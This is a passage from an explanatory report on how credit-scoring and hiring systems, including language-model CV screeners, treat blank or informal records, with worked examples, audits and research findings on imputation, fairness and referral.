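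They took 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to surgeon, and wrote a baseline CV for each that met every requirement but showed none of the preferred qualifications. They then made 14 variants of each CV by adding up to three preferred qualifications or removing up to three required ones. Each model judged each of the 210 CVs 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations across all models. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the judgement moved in the expected direction.

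| Model | Three extras raised the shortlisting rate | Three extras raised the score out of 100 | Removing three requirements lowered the shortlisting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 14 | 11 |

When the models had to choose between "shortlist" and "reject", the missing extras rarely made a difference. A shortlisting rate can fail to rise either because the model already shortlists the baseline CV every time or because it rejects the CV with or without the extras. The last column helps to tell these apart, because a rate can fall only if it started above zero. GPT-OSS must have shortlisted the baseline CV at least some of the time in 11 jobs. Adding extras never raised its rate, so it probably accepted most of these candidates already. Nemotron's answers hardly changed in either direction,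 so it is hard to tell which explanation applies.

DeepSeek is a partial exception. In four jobs, it shortlisted candidates more often when they had the extras, so it must have rejected some who met every requirement but lacked the extras.

Scores out of 100 were much more sensitive than shortlisting decisions. For a software engineer, MiniMax gave the baseline CV an average of 72.0, the version with three extras 81.2, and the version without three of the requirements 59.5. It shortlisted all three every time. An employer that interviews everyone the model shortlists would therefore interview the baseline candidate, but one that interviews only the 20 highest scorers out of 300 applicants might not.

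Scoring a candidate higher for a preferred qualification is reasonable if the other candidates lack it, but some may have it and not have thought to put it on their CV. Roy and colleagues also tried a checklist on which the model marked each qualification as "present", "absent" or "unclear". This distinguishes skills a candidate lacks from skills the CV doesn't mention, and a recruiter could ask about every "unclear". The models reliably detected extras that the researchers had added. They were less reliable at detecting a missing requirement, with success rates from 26 per cent for MiniMax to 87 per cent for DeepSeek.

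### The missing test of informal work

There is no good published test of how language models score informal work on a CV. None of the CVs in Roy's experiment had a gap or a cash job. Keita and colleagues list nine earlier audits of language models in hiring, which varied names, nationality, gender, disability or background activities, but not gaps or informal work. The list is only a selection, but their own much larger experiment also kept every person's work history the same.

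The method for such a test already exists. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, devised the approach that Roy's team used to build its CVs. They wanted to know whether models choose the better candidate, which is difficult with real applicants because people disagree about who is better. They therefore wrote pairs of CVs in which the answer follows from a rule:

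- If one candidate has every relevant qualification that the other has, and at least one more, the model should choose that candidate.
- If both have the same relevant qualifications, the model should decline to choose.

When the candidates differed by a single qualification, the nine models tested chose the stronger one in 44 to 93 per cent of pairs. When they differed by three, the range was 73 to 99 per cent. Most models' errors were refusals to choose, and only Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, picked the weaker candidate in most of its errors. Castleman and colleagues caution that a good screening system must do well on such pairs, but that doing well doesn't prove a system is good. On real CVs from an online forum, the models chose correctly about 9 percentage points less often on average.

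A researcher could write two versions of Marta's CV, one describing her six years at the stall and one leaving them out. The first rule would settle which version a model should score higher for a job in a shop. The version with the stall includes everything in the other, plus relevant experience, so a model that didn't score it higher would be treating her informal work as if it had never happened.

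A second pair could compare six years at the stall with six years of the same duties at a named shop, with a manager as referee. Neither rule settles this comparison until the employer decides whether a reference it can check counts as a qualification. The test would still show how many points the model deducts for lacking an employer's name, and the employer could then decide whether the deduction was reasonable.

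The researcher would also have to rule out effects of wording. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote CVs for 102 invented candidates and presented the same facts in four other ways, for example as paragraphs instead of bullet points. Across six small open models, between 28 and 46 per cent of comparisons between two candidates came out differently after the change. A difference between the stall and the shop could therefore come from the phrasing alone. The researcher would need to word each CV in several ways and show each pair in both orders, since all four of Roy's models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second.

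Chen and Xiao's finding may also matter to informal workers, because someone who has never needed a CV is less likely to know the usual format and might get a different score from an equally experienced person who knows it.

### Experiments that supplied the missing record

In everyday data, people with a work record also differ in other ways from people without one, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the record itself. Recruiters in Ghent and language models judged invented people, whose scores can't be compared with any real ability. Three field experiments avoided both problems by randomly choosing real jobseekers to receive a record or a way to show one. Random assignment made the two groups equally able on average, so if the chosen jobseekers did better, the lack of a visible record must have been holding back the others.

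Amanda Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, ran an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. She advertised data-entry jobs lasting about ten hours, and 3,767 people applied. She hired 952 of them at random and afterwards gave them public evaluations, randomly choosing who got a detailed one and who got a brief one. Over the next two months, the hired workers who had no previous jobs on the site earned nearly three times as much as similar workers she hadn't hired. Detailed evaluations improved workers' later employment more than brief ones did.

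Ten hours of typing might have taught the workers something, but hardly enough to triple their earnings. Comparing the two kinds of evaluation also helps to rule out learning as the explanation, because both groups had done the same work and differed only in how much other employers could find out about it.

Pallais explains why employers don't hire beginners even though hiring them would benefit the market as a whole. Suppose a beginner's work is worth $3 an hour on average, her wage is $3, and supervising her costs 50 cents. The first employer loses 50 cents an hour. If she turns out to be excellent, her work may be worth $5, but every other employer can read her evaluation and offer her nearly that much. The first employer therefore can't recover the cost of discovering her ability, so each employer prefers to let another hire her first, even if they all judge the average beginner correctly.

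Some of the workers' gains probably came from jobs that others would otherwise have had. Pallais took this into account and estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the experiment's cost.

*The Value of Reference Letters* (Abel, Burger and Piraino, 2020) studied people in South Africa in a position more like Marta's, who had worked but had no proof of it. The researchers sent out job applications with and without a letter from a former employer. Those with a letter received 60 per cent more callbacks, mainly because of its effect for women. Employers also used the information in the letters to pick out more able applicants. In a second experiment, the researchers encouraged jobseekers to get a letter and use it, which raised women's rates of interviews and employment.

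A letter doesn't change what someone did in an earlier job, so the extra callbacks are ones that applicants had been missing because they had no letter. Applicants can only get one if a former employer is willing to write it. Marta worked for herself, and the experiment doesn't show whether a letter from her wholesaler would be as persuasive.

A skills test can take the place of a missing work history. In *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills*, Carranza, Garlick and colleagues (2022) assessed 6,891 young jobseekers in Johannesburg on skills such as numeracy, communication and planning. One group received certificates with their names and results to show employers. About three and a half months later, about 36 per cent of this group were employed, compared with 31 per cent of jobseekers who had received no results, a relative increase of 17 per cent. Their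 average earnings were 34 per cent higher.

Learning their own results might have helped these people apply for more suitable jobs, even if employers never saw them. The researchers therefore gave another group the same results in a form without names, which was hard to use as proof. This group changed their job search and their beliefs about their skills in similar ways, but their employment and earnings rose by less. The difference between the two groups shows how much it helped to let employers see the results. When the researchers sent results directly to firms, callbacks also rose.

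These are average effects, and a certificate with poor results could harm the person who holds it. The benefit may also depend on most applicants not having one. If certificates became common, employers might assume that anyone who applied without one had done poorly on the test, and jobseekers who never had the chance to take it would have a new gap in their CVs.

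## Model designs that do not punish a blank

The skills certificates in Johannesburg gave employers a record they had lacked. Developers of scoring software usually have to work with the records that exist, but they decide how a gap affects the score. Marta can get six different scores from the same data, depending on the design.

### Defining the outcome and the blanks

The developer should first define the outcome, because a model can learn a penalty for missing records from it. *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) tests a neural network that uses the pattern of blanks, partly on a public dataset of 100,000 people with 304 inputs, 41 of which have gaps. The network clearly outperformed an ordinary network, XGBoost and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). But the outcome in that dataset is a credit rating between 300 and 839, not repayment. If the rating formula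 takes points off files with few records, a model that predicts the rating perfectly will take off the same points.

The next step is to list, for each input, every reason it could be blank, and to give the reasons different codes. Suppose Marta's lender asks how many months ago an applicant last paid late:

| What the lender knows | Code |
|---|---|
| The file shows loans, and none was ever late | None |
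| The bureau found no file, or its reply never arrived | Unknown |
| The applicant has never had a loan, so no payment could be late | Not applicable |

"None" is a real answer and should get its own points. "Not applicable" is also a correct record and should not be filled in with a number. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a health survey that asks whether people needed care for an illness or injury. Those who answer no skip the question about how quickly they got care, so an estimate of their waiting time would be meaningless. Only "unknown" needs one of the treatments below.

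### Six scores for Marta

Suppose the lender has 600 past borrowers who, like Marta, have a savings account. It lent to all of them as a trial, so it knows every outcome and selective labels don't distort the figures.

| Loan history | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Short | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Blank | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| All | 600 | 54 | 9% |

The lender uses the scale from the earlier examples, with even odds at 450 and another 50 points each time the odds of repayment double. Its cut-off is 600. Marta's loan history is blank, and her score depends on the treatment:

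| Treatment of the blank | Estimated risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the commonest value, "long" | 6.8% | 639 |
| Average over the likely values | 8.0% | 626 |
| Neutral points | 9.0% | 617 |
| Floor at 10 points below neutral | 10.2% | 607 |
| Missing indicator or separate model | 14.0% | 581 |
| Lowest points for the input | 20.0% | 550 |

The first four treatments get her the loan and the last two don't.

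### Deleting cases and filling in values

The simplest treatment is to delete every past borrower with a blank before training. That leaves 500 borrowers here, from whom the model learns the correct default rates for long and short histories. In general, deletion gives the right rates if defaulters are no more likely to have a blank than other people with the same inputs. But it can waste a lot of data. If each of 20 inputs is blank for one person in 20, independently of the others, only 36 per cent of cases are complete. Deletion also provides no way to score Marta, so the lender has to add a second rule for applicants with blanks, which determines her result.

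Single imputation gives each blank one estimated value. If the developer fills in "long" throughout the training data, the "long" category grows to 500 borrowers with 34 defaults, and its default rate rises from 5 to 6.8 per cent. Marta gains, but the 400 people who really have long histories drop from 662 points to 639. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study that built a dementia risk score from the UK Biobank health data, explains that filling blanks with a mean or median concentrates people at one value, and that using the most common answer inflates one category. The score's developers instead filled each blank with the value of a randomly chosen person. This preserves the overall distribution, but the result depends on the draw. If Marta's lender did the same when scoring her, using the default rates from complete cases, she would get 662 points four times in five and 550 otherwise.

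Multiple imputation averages out most of that luck. The lender makes, say, 20 copies of her application and gives each a history drawn from people with similar answers. It then scores every copy and averages the estimated risks. About 16 copies will get a long history and four a short one, so the average will be about 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent.

This assumes that the blanks are missing at random, so that savers without a recorded history resemble other savers. In the invented data they don't, since 14 per cent of those without a recorded history default. The method also gives Marta an average of other people's histories, although she has never had a bank loan and so has no true value to recover.

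### Letting the model learn from the blank

A missing indicator lets the model estimate a separate effect for people with blanks. *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) shows that in a linear model with enough data, the indicator does no harm when blanks carry no information. When blanks do carry information, the indicator's weight reflects the difference in average outcome between people whose value is missing and people whose value is recorded. In the lender's data that difference is 14 − 8 = 6 percentage points.

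Feng and his co-authors explain that the indicator is also a form of imputation, because a linear model scores a blank as if the input's value were the indicator's weight divided by the input's weight. If each year of loan history adds 20 points and a blank subtracts 30, a blank scores the same as a history of minus one and a half years.

The estimate is less certain when it is based on few people. With 14 defaults among 100 borrowers, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 22 per cent, so much of Marta's lower score could be due to chance. *Missing Data and Prediction* (2017), which combines indicators with multiple imputation, suggests applying shrinkage to the indicators' weights. When few past borrowers had blanks, this would move Marta's score closer to those of similar people with records. The indicator also depends on blanks keeping their old meaning, which a new branch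 or data supplier can change.

A single indicator shifts everyone with a blank by the same amount. The developer can instead train a separate model for each pattern of available inputs, so that savings, for instance, count for more when there is no loan history. With only these two inputs, Marta's result is the same 14 per cent. With ten inputs that can each be blank, there are 1,024 patterns, and most will have too few past borrowers for a reliable model. Feng's team tried to solve this by grouping similar patterns into clusters, but on two of its datasets most trials found no more than one cluster.

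Studies disagree about how well indicators predict. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) found that indicators generally improved accuracy, even when the researchers had deleted values completely at random. When the researchers shuffled the indicators so that they no longer showed which values were missing, accuracy fell for every model except XGBoost, where it didn't change. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which predicts bloodstream infections in hospital patients, reports that every imputation method did better with indicators added, but that these combinations were barely better than indicators alone.

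*On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels in prediction* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for medicine. It finds that both methods are unlikely to be broadly suitable and that averaging over imputations is likely to come closest to a standard. The main problem it identifies is that the outcome itself may influence which values are missing, and comparing the accuracy of different methods is an unreliable way to detect this. Its experiments were not designed to find the point at which indicators become acceptable.

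Part of this disagreement is about where people will use the model. An indicator can improve accuracy on data from the same source and still fail at another hospital or branch, where values go missing for other reasons. None of these comparisons tests whether it is fair for an accurate indicator to lower the score of someone like Marta because of how other people with blanks behaved.

### Neutral points and who pays for them

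A lender may decide not to draw any conclusion from a blank. In *I Prefer Not To Say*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) worked out how to do this for customers who decline to share optional data, such as readings from a health insurer's fitness app. The model should give these customers the best estimate for everyone with the same basic facts, including people who did share the optional data. For Marta, that means everyone with a savings account.

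The training method is simple when only one input can be blank. The developer copies each complete record, deletes the optional value from the copy but keeps the outcome, and adds the copy to the training data. In the example, 500 copies join the 100 real blanks. The blank group then has 600 members and 54 defaults, so the model learns a default rate of 9 per cent for that group. It still predicts 5 or 20 per cent for people who show a history. Leemann and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has the smallest error among all models that infer nothing from the blank.

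Neutral points on a scorecard are a cruder version because they treat a blank as the average for all applicants, whatever else the lender knows about the person. If savers tend to have longer loan histories than other people, Marta would do better with the average for savers.

Leemann's team tested the method on eight real datasets. In six, the researchers created the blanks and made them depend on the missing value, so the blanks were informative. One dataset covers US defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and the optional input was the number of previous offences. A model without that input gave a favourable prediction to 51.2 per cent of the people who hadn't shared it. A model that used the input, with zeros for the blanks, gave one to only 32.9 per cent of them. With the copying method, the figure was 51.3 per cent.

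The method made predictions less accurate. In a version of the test where people shared the number only if it helped them, the ordinary model was wrong for 36.7 per cent of defendants and the neutral one for 40.9 per cent. Leaving the number out of the model raised the error to 42.9 per cent, so the neutral model kept about a third of the accuracy gained from using it. In a dataset on incomes, the three error rates were 14.9, 15.9 and 16.1 per cent.

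Money shows who bears this cost. A cut-off of 600 means eight good borrowers for every bad one, which suits a lender that earns $75 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default. With neutral points, the lender approves the 100 people with blanks and expects nine defaults and a profit of $1,425. It actually gets 14 defaults:

86 × $75 − 14 × $600 = −$1,950

The lender can accept the loss, or recover it by charging each of its 500 approved borrowers an extra $3.90. Among people with blanks, 86 get and repay a loan that the indicator would have denied them. The other 14 get a loan they can't repay, which may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. A welfare agency using neutral points would pass the cost to taxpayers, or to other claimants if its budget were fixed.

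If the 14 per cent rate was mostly bad luck, giving blanks neutral points causes little or no loss. It causes a real loss only if blanks continue to predict default, and that loss grows with the share of applicants who have them.

### Floors and hidden records

A floor is a compromise between an indicator and neutral points. The lender calculates the neutral score and lets a blank lower it by no more than a stated amount, such as 10 points. If people with blanks are better risks than average, the model can still raise their scores. In the example, Marta gets 607 and the lender's loss is the same $1,950, because it approves the same people. The limit should apply to all blanks together, because a 10-point limit on each blank would let someone with seven blanks lose 70 points.

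Both designs give people a reason to hide bad records. A borrower with a short history scores 550 by showing it and 617 by leaving it blank. If all 100 such borrowers hid their histories, the lender would approve them too, and its loss would grow from $1,950 to $7,950. If it then updated its estimate, it would see 34 defaults among 200 blanks, a rate of 17 per cent. Marta would then get 564 points, fewer than the ordinary indicator gave her.

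Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, study this problem using the example of US college admissions. Applicants may take the SAT, the ACT or both, and may report only their better score. Ideally, the college would admit someone who took only the ACT and did well. But if it did, applicants with a high ACT score and a low SAT score would hide the SAT score. With the numbers in the example, the most accurate rule that accounts for this hiding rejects everyone who reports only a high ACT score, including those who never took the SAT.

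Krishnaswamy and colleagues require that revealing more never lowers a person's result. One of their designs combines several models, each with a fixed list of required inputs, and gives every applicant the best result from the models whose inputs they have all reported. Another is a logistic regression in which each reported value can only add to the score. A blank adds nothing, so it never scores higher than a reported value would, much like a scorecard set to give blanks the lowest points.

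Guaranteeing a minimum score to people with a blank conflicts with rewarding people for revealing their records. If revealing a record can never lower a score, a person with a bad record must score at least as high as a similar person with a blank. A lender that guarantees 607 points to savers with a blank would therefore also have to guarantee 607 to savers with short histories.

The problem is more serious when the applicant supplies the record. Marta could leave a mobile-money statement out of her application, but an applicant can't easily hide a credit file that the lender requests from the bureau. Neutral points are therefore safer for records the lender collects itself.

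### Fairness between groups and fairness to people with blanks

Most research on fairness and missing data compares groups such as men and women. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, were among the first to study the two together. They took three datasets, on incomes, reoffending and survival on the *Titanic*, split each into rows with and without blanks, and measured how much more often one group had the good outcome in each part. The gap was smaller in rows with blanks in all six comparisons. In the income data, for example, among complete rows the share of men earning over $50,000 was 19.9 percentage points higher than the share of women, but among rows with blanks it was only 11.2 points higher.

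Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that such rows are "fairer" and that developers should not delete them routinely. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, point out that the gap may be smaller in those rows because good outcomes are rarer there for everyone. If 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women earn over the limit, the gap is 20 points. If the shares are 12 and 4 per cent, the gap is 8 points, although men are still three times as likely to earn that much. The 2019 results are a good reason to check what deletion removes, but they don't show that people with blanks get fairer treatment.

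Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, asked whether a developer could fill in the blanks and then apply a standard fairness method. One of the three problems they found is that the best single value to fill in can suit one group better than another, even if blanks occur at random within each. Suppose loan histories average eight years in one group and four in another, with equal variation within each, and the first group has four fifths of the blanks. The best value is then 7.2 years, which is 0.8 years from the first group's average and 3.2 from the second's. Another problem arises when the institution using the model fills in blanks differently from the developer who trained it, which can make a model unfair even if it was fair in training.

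Their best-known result is that no way of filling in blanks is fair for every later use. They call an imputation suitable for a type of model if it lets that type achieve both a low error and a small difference in error between groups. They prove that, for some data, two types of model have no suitable imputation in common.

An invented example shows how the effect of filling in a blank can depend on the model. Everyone in group A has a recorded value of 5 and defaults, while everyone in group B has a blank and repays. One type of model can only approve people above 5, and another can only approve people below 5. If the blanks are filled with 6, the first model decides every case correctly, but the second refuses all of group B. Filling them with 4 does the reverse.

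Under the theorem, a lender may still find a suitable imputation for its own model, but a data supplier can't fill in the blanks once and promise that the result will be fair in every model its customers build.

Jeong and colleagues instead trained a set of decision trees without imputation. An optimisation program chooses each question together with the branch for blanks, minimising a weighted sum of the error and the difference between groups. To save time, they stopped training each tree after 60 seconds and combined many trees by voting. On the COMPAS data, the combined trees were more accurate than three existing fairness methods with imputation at the same difference between groups. On the income data, they tied with the best of those methods. On a survey of US high-school students, they were more accurate when the researchers allowed a larger difference between groups, but one of the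 other methods had a smaller difference.

Feng's team then adapted existing fairness methods to handle blanks. The team proved that filling in blanks first can greatly reduce accuracy under a fairness rule, whatever values the developer fills in and however much data there is, because the pattern of blanks is lost. In the worst cases the team constructed, the accuracy loss approaches a third of all predictions. In experiments on the COMPAS and income data, indicators did about as well as imputation when blanks were random or depended only on recorded facts, and better when blanks depended on the missing values.

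That advice conflicts with neutral points because the two teams protect different people. Feng's fairness rule requires similar error rates for groups such as men and women. If blanks are equally common and equally informative in both groups, a model can satisfy the rule even if it takes 36 points off everyone with a blank, lowering Marta from 617 to 581. Leemann's rule would forbid the deduction. A lender could therefore pass a fairness audit by sex and race while still penalising missing records.

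### Newer tests of deletion and thin files

Bhatti and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the German credit, US income and COMPAS datasets. They started with complete data and created blanks at a rate of 50 per cent under each of Rubin's three mechanisms. They then either deleted the incomplete cases or filled in the blanks by one of three simple methods, and trained four types of model on the results. Deletion most often produced the smallest differences between groups, while filling in the most common value, or copying values from similar people, produced the largest. The reason the values were missing had little effect on average.

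The researchers tested every model on complete records, so the study shows only how blanks in the training data affect people with full records. For those people it seems to favour deletion, but it can't show what would happen to Marta, whom a model trained by deletion can't score.

In August 2026, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, tested models on people they classed as having thin files. They used household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Their hybrid model starts with a logistic-regression scorecard and adds a correction from boosted trees. The table gives each model's area under the curve (AUC) for the thin-file group:

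| Model | AUC, thin-file group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.782 | 0.700–0.852 |
| XGBoost | 0.856 | 0.785–0.923 |
| Hybrid | 0.840 | 0.770–0.911 |

The hybrid improved on logistic regression by 0.058 in this group, compared with 0.015 among everyone tested. This suggests more flexible models may help most where records are thin, but the definitions make the result hard to apply to lending.

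The surveys contain no credit files. Kanziga and colleagues defined "thin file" as roughly the lowest quarter on an index of education, phone access and formal work. The index measures disadvantage more than missing records. A graduate with a phone and an office job who has never borrowed would probably fall outside the group, and a farmhand with little schooling who has repaid several bank loans could fall inside it. The survey data have no missing values, so the study couldn't test any treatment of blanks.

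Another problem is that the models predicted whether a person had a bank account, not whether they would repay a loan. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this and present the work as a study of who gets through a lender's first check. They note that someone may lack an account because there is no branch nearby. A lender that used such a score to choose borrowers would turn people down because people like them had been left out before. Only 2.4 per cent of the group's 1,559 members, or about 37 people, had an account, so the ranges in the table are wide and overlap.

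### The blank-out audit

An auditor can test any of these designs by deleting records from people whose outcomes are known:

1. Choose people with full records whom the developer did not use for training.
2. Find out which fields are blank together in real applications, and delete the same combinations.
3. Delete them from the original data, before other software can turn a blank into a zero, and run the whole process again, including the lender's approval rules.
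4. Compare the estimated risks before and after with how many people actually defaulted.
5. Group all applicants, including those whose records were blank to begin with, by how much record they have, and report the error rates for each group.

Suppose the auditor had new borrowers who matched the example exactly. The 500 with a recorded history have an average estimated risk of 8 per cent, and 8 per cent of them default. After the deletion, the model with the indicator estimates a risk of 14 per cent for all of them, while the model with neutral points estimates 9 per cent. The auditor should compare risks rather than points, because points follow a logarithmic scale. The 500 borrowers' individual scores average 640 points, but a score based on their true average risk would be 626, so their points would fall even without a penalty.

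The increase from 8 to 14 per cent shows how strongly a blank affects the model's score, but it doesn't show that the effect is wrong for people who really have no record. To check this, the auditor can use a comparison from Leemann and colleagues: train a second model without the loan-history input and score those people with both models. The second model predicts a 9 per cent risk of default for them and the first predicts 14, so the blank adds 5 points. Since 14 per cent of them did default, the addition is correct on average, but it still penalises anyone in the group who, like Marta, is a better risk than that average.

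The last step shows what the averages mean for decisions. With a cut-off of 600, the lender would refuse these people who would have repaid:

| Loan history | People who repaid | Refused with the indicator | Refused with neutral points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Short | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Blank | 86 | 86 | 0 |

The auditor should also report the default rate among approved borrowers. With neutral points, this is 5 per cent for people with long histories and 14 per cent for people with blanks. Without that figure, a lender could make its refusals look better by approving everyone.

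The test is imperfect because deleting twenty years of loans from an application doesn't make it look like a cash trader's. Other parts of the application, such as a mortgage or a salaried job, still reflect the old record, and the model may never have seen such a combination. Deleting realistic sets of fields reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With a language model that reads CVs, deleting a job also changes the length and wording of the text, so the auditor would have to try several versions.

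The audit also describes how applicants behave under the current rules. If the lender switched to neutral points for blanks and applicants learned of it, some would start to hide bad records, and the default rate among people with blanks would rise.

Selective labels limit the audit as well. The invented lender could fill in the last row of the table because it had lent to everyone as a trial. A real lender that has always refused people without a file has no repayment data for that row, and it has no data at all on people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

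## Second looks, trial approvals and records from outside the file

However a lender treats blanks, it can't learn from them how the people it has always refused would have repaid. But it can pass their applications to a person who finds out more, approve some of them as a trial, or look for records that credit bureaus don't hold. Each option takes money or time, and applicants usually bear part of that burden.

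### When to refer a case

Since the 1970s, developers have built models that can return no decision, a practice called abstention. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes abstaining when a mistake is likely or when the case is very unlike the training data. Either could apply to Marta. If the lender has lent to 100 people with blank histories and 14 defaulted, her case is a close call. If it has never lent to anyone with a blank history, the model's risk estimate for her is a guess.

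For a close call, the lender can compare average costs. Suppose it earns $75 on a repaid loan and loses $600 on a default, as in the earlier example. If an applicant's chance of default is p, approving her costs 600p on average, and refusing her costs 75(1 − p) in lost profit. Suppose a review costs $50, made up of $30 in staff time and $20 for the reviewer's own mistakes. The lender should refer the case when

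50 < 600p and 50 < 75(1 − p)

Both conditions hold when the risk is between 8.3 and 33.3 per cent.

| Estimated risk | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Cost of referring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 | $71 | $50 | Approve |
| 14% | $84 | $65 | $50 | Refer |
| 40% | $240 | $45 | $50 | Refuse |

At 14 per cent, Marta's case should go to a reviewer, but only if the reviewer can learn something new, for example by phoning her wholesaler. A reviewer with only the same empty file can do no better than refuse her, and the review would add $30 in staff time to the $65 cost of refusing her.

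This comparison needs a reliable value for p, which the lender doesn't have if it has never lent to anyone like Marta. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) gives a rule based on worst-case costs, using job callbacks as its example. An employer should defer the decision when deferring costs less, in the worst case, than either calling back an unsuitable applicant or passing over a suitable one. By the same rule, the lender would refer Marta, because $50 is less than both $75 and $600.

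Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, study systems that refer a case when its entropy is above a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is balanced between two outcomes:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 1, and 1, its maximum, when the probability is 50 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 would refer people for review if their risk was between about 24 and 76 per cent. That suits a lender poorly, because its two mistakes have very different costs. Marta, at 14 per cent, would get no review, while someone at 40 per cent would get one even though refusing is cheaper. Entropy also does not reflect how much evidence supports the estimate. A risk of 14 per cent has the same entropy whether it comes from 100 past borrowers or 10,000.

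### How a referral becomes a slow refusal

Suppose the lender refers 100 people like Marta, 86 of whom would repay. The reviewers ask everyone for three months of payslips. Thirty people give up, the reviewers refuse 50 who can't send any, and 20 get a loan. The model's log contains no refusals, and the lender may count the 30 as withdrawals, but 80 of the 100 have no loan. An immediate refusal would at least have let those 80 apply elsewhere sooner.

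Sargeant's team describes this as a two-track process. Applicants from groups with little data wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers, while everyone else gets a quick and consistent answer. The team cites evidence that most human overrides of a model are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. A few decision-makers recognise when a model is wrong because it had too little data, but nobody has found a way to identify these decision-makers in advance.

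*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can also widen the gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose a model misjudges 100 of 1,000 applicants with long files and 30 of 100 with thin files. The lender refers the cases with the least confident predictions, which are 200 long files, including 80 of the mistakes, and 50 thin files, including 10. Among the remaining cases, the error rate falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent for long files but rises from 30 to 40 per cent for thin ones. The overall rate falls from 11.8 to 4.7 per cent, so a lender that looked only at this figure would think the system had improved.

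Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the loan officer every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They argue that withholding predictions is hard to justify when a flag would do less harm, but they don't claim that flags lead to better decisions. An officer might refuse an applicant with a favourable prediction because it was flagged. A flag also does little for someone with an empty file, whose prediction is only an average.

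A lender can show where delay amounts to refusal by reporting waiting times, withdrawals and approvals separately for referred applicants. It can tell reviewers which substitutes for a payslip they may accept, such as a supplier's account book. It should also set a deadline for each review and decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes. If the application is then refused automatically, the lender loses nothing by delaying, whereas approving it unless the reviewer has found a reason to refuse means the lender has to examine it.

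### Interviewing people to learn about them

A reviewer can phone Marta's wholesaler, but Zoe, the school leaver, has no past work to check. Employers can learn how applicants like her perform only by interviewing or hiring some of them.

Computer scientists call the underlying choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. A gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try one that might pay better. One solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which ranks each option by an optimistic estimate:

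score = estimate + α × uncertainty

The weight α determines how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose an employer has one interview left and must choose between Marta and Tom, an invented shop assistant with a conventional CV. The model gives Tom a 30 per cent chance of being hired if interviewed, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 3 points. It gives Marta 25 per cent with a standard error of 8, because few market traders have applied before. With α at 1.96, the scores are:

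Tom: 30 + 1.96 × 3 = 35.9

Marta: 25 + 1.96 × 8 = 40.7

The employer interviews Marta, although a rule based on the estimates alone would choose Tom. A cautious rule that subtracted the same margins would put Tom even further ahead, at 24.1 to 9.3. The bonus shrinks as the employer interviews more traders. If the estimate stays at 25 per cent while the standard error falls to 5, the next trader scores 34.8 and the employer chooses Tom.

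Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this rule on 88,666 job applications to a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants after reading their applications, and one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained two models on the applications from 2016 and 2017. The standard model chose the people with the highest estimated chance of being hired, and the exploring model added a bonus with α set to 1.96. Both then selected interviewees from the 39,947 later applicants and updated their estimates after every 100.

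| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of all applicants. The exploring model selected far more of them for interviews than the recruiters did, and the applicants it selected were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. It led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. When Li's team removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

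The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because most of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar records. That works only if recruiters weren't responding to something important outside the data. This is plausible because they saw only the online application. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and people chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than people chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters don't seem to have been detecting ability that the data missed.

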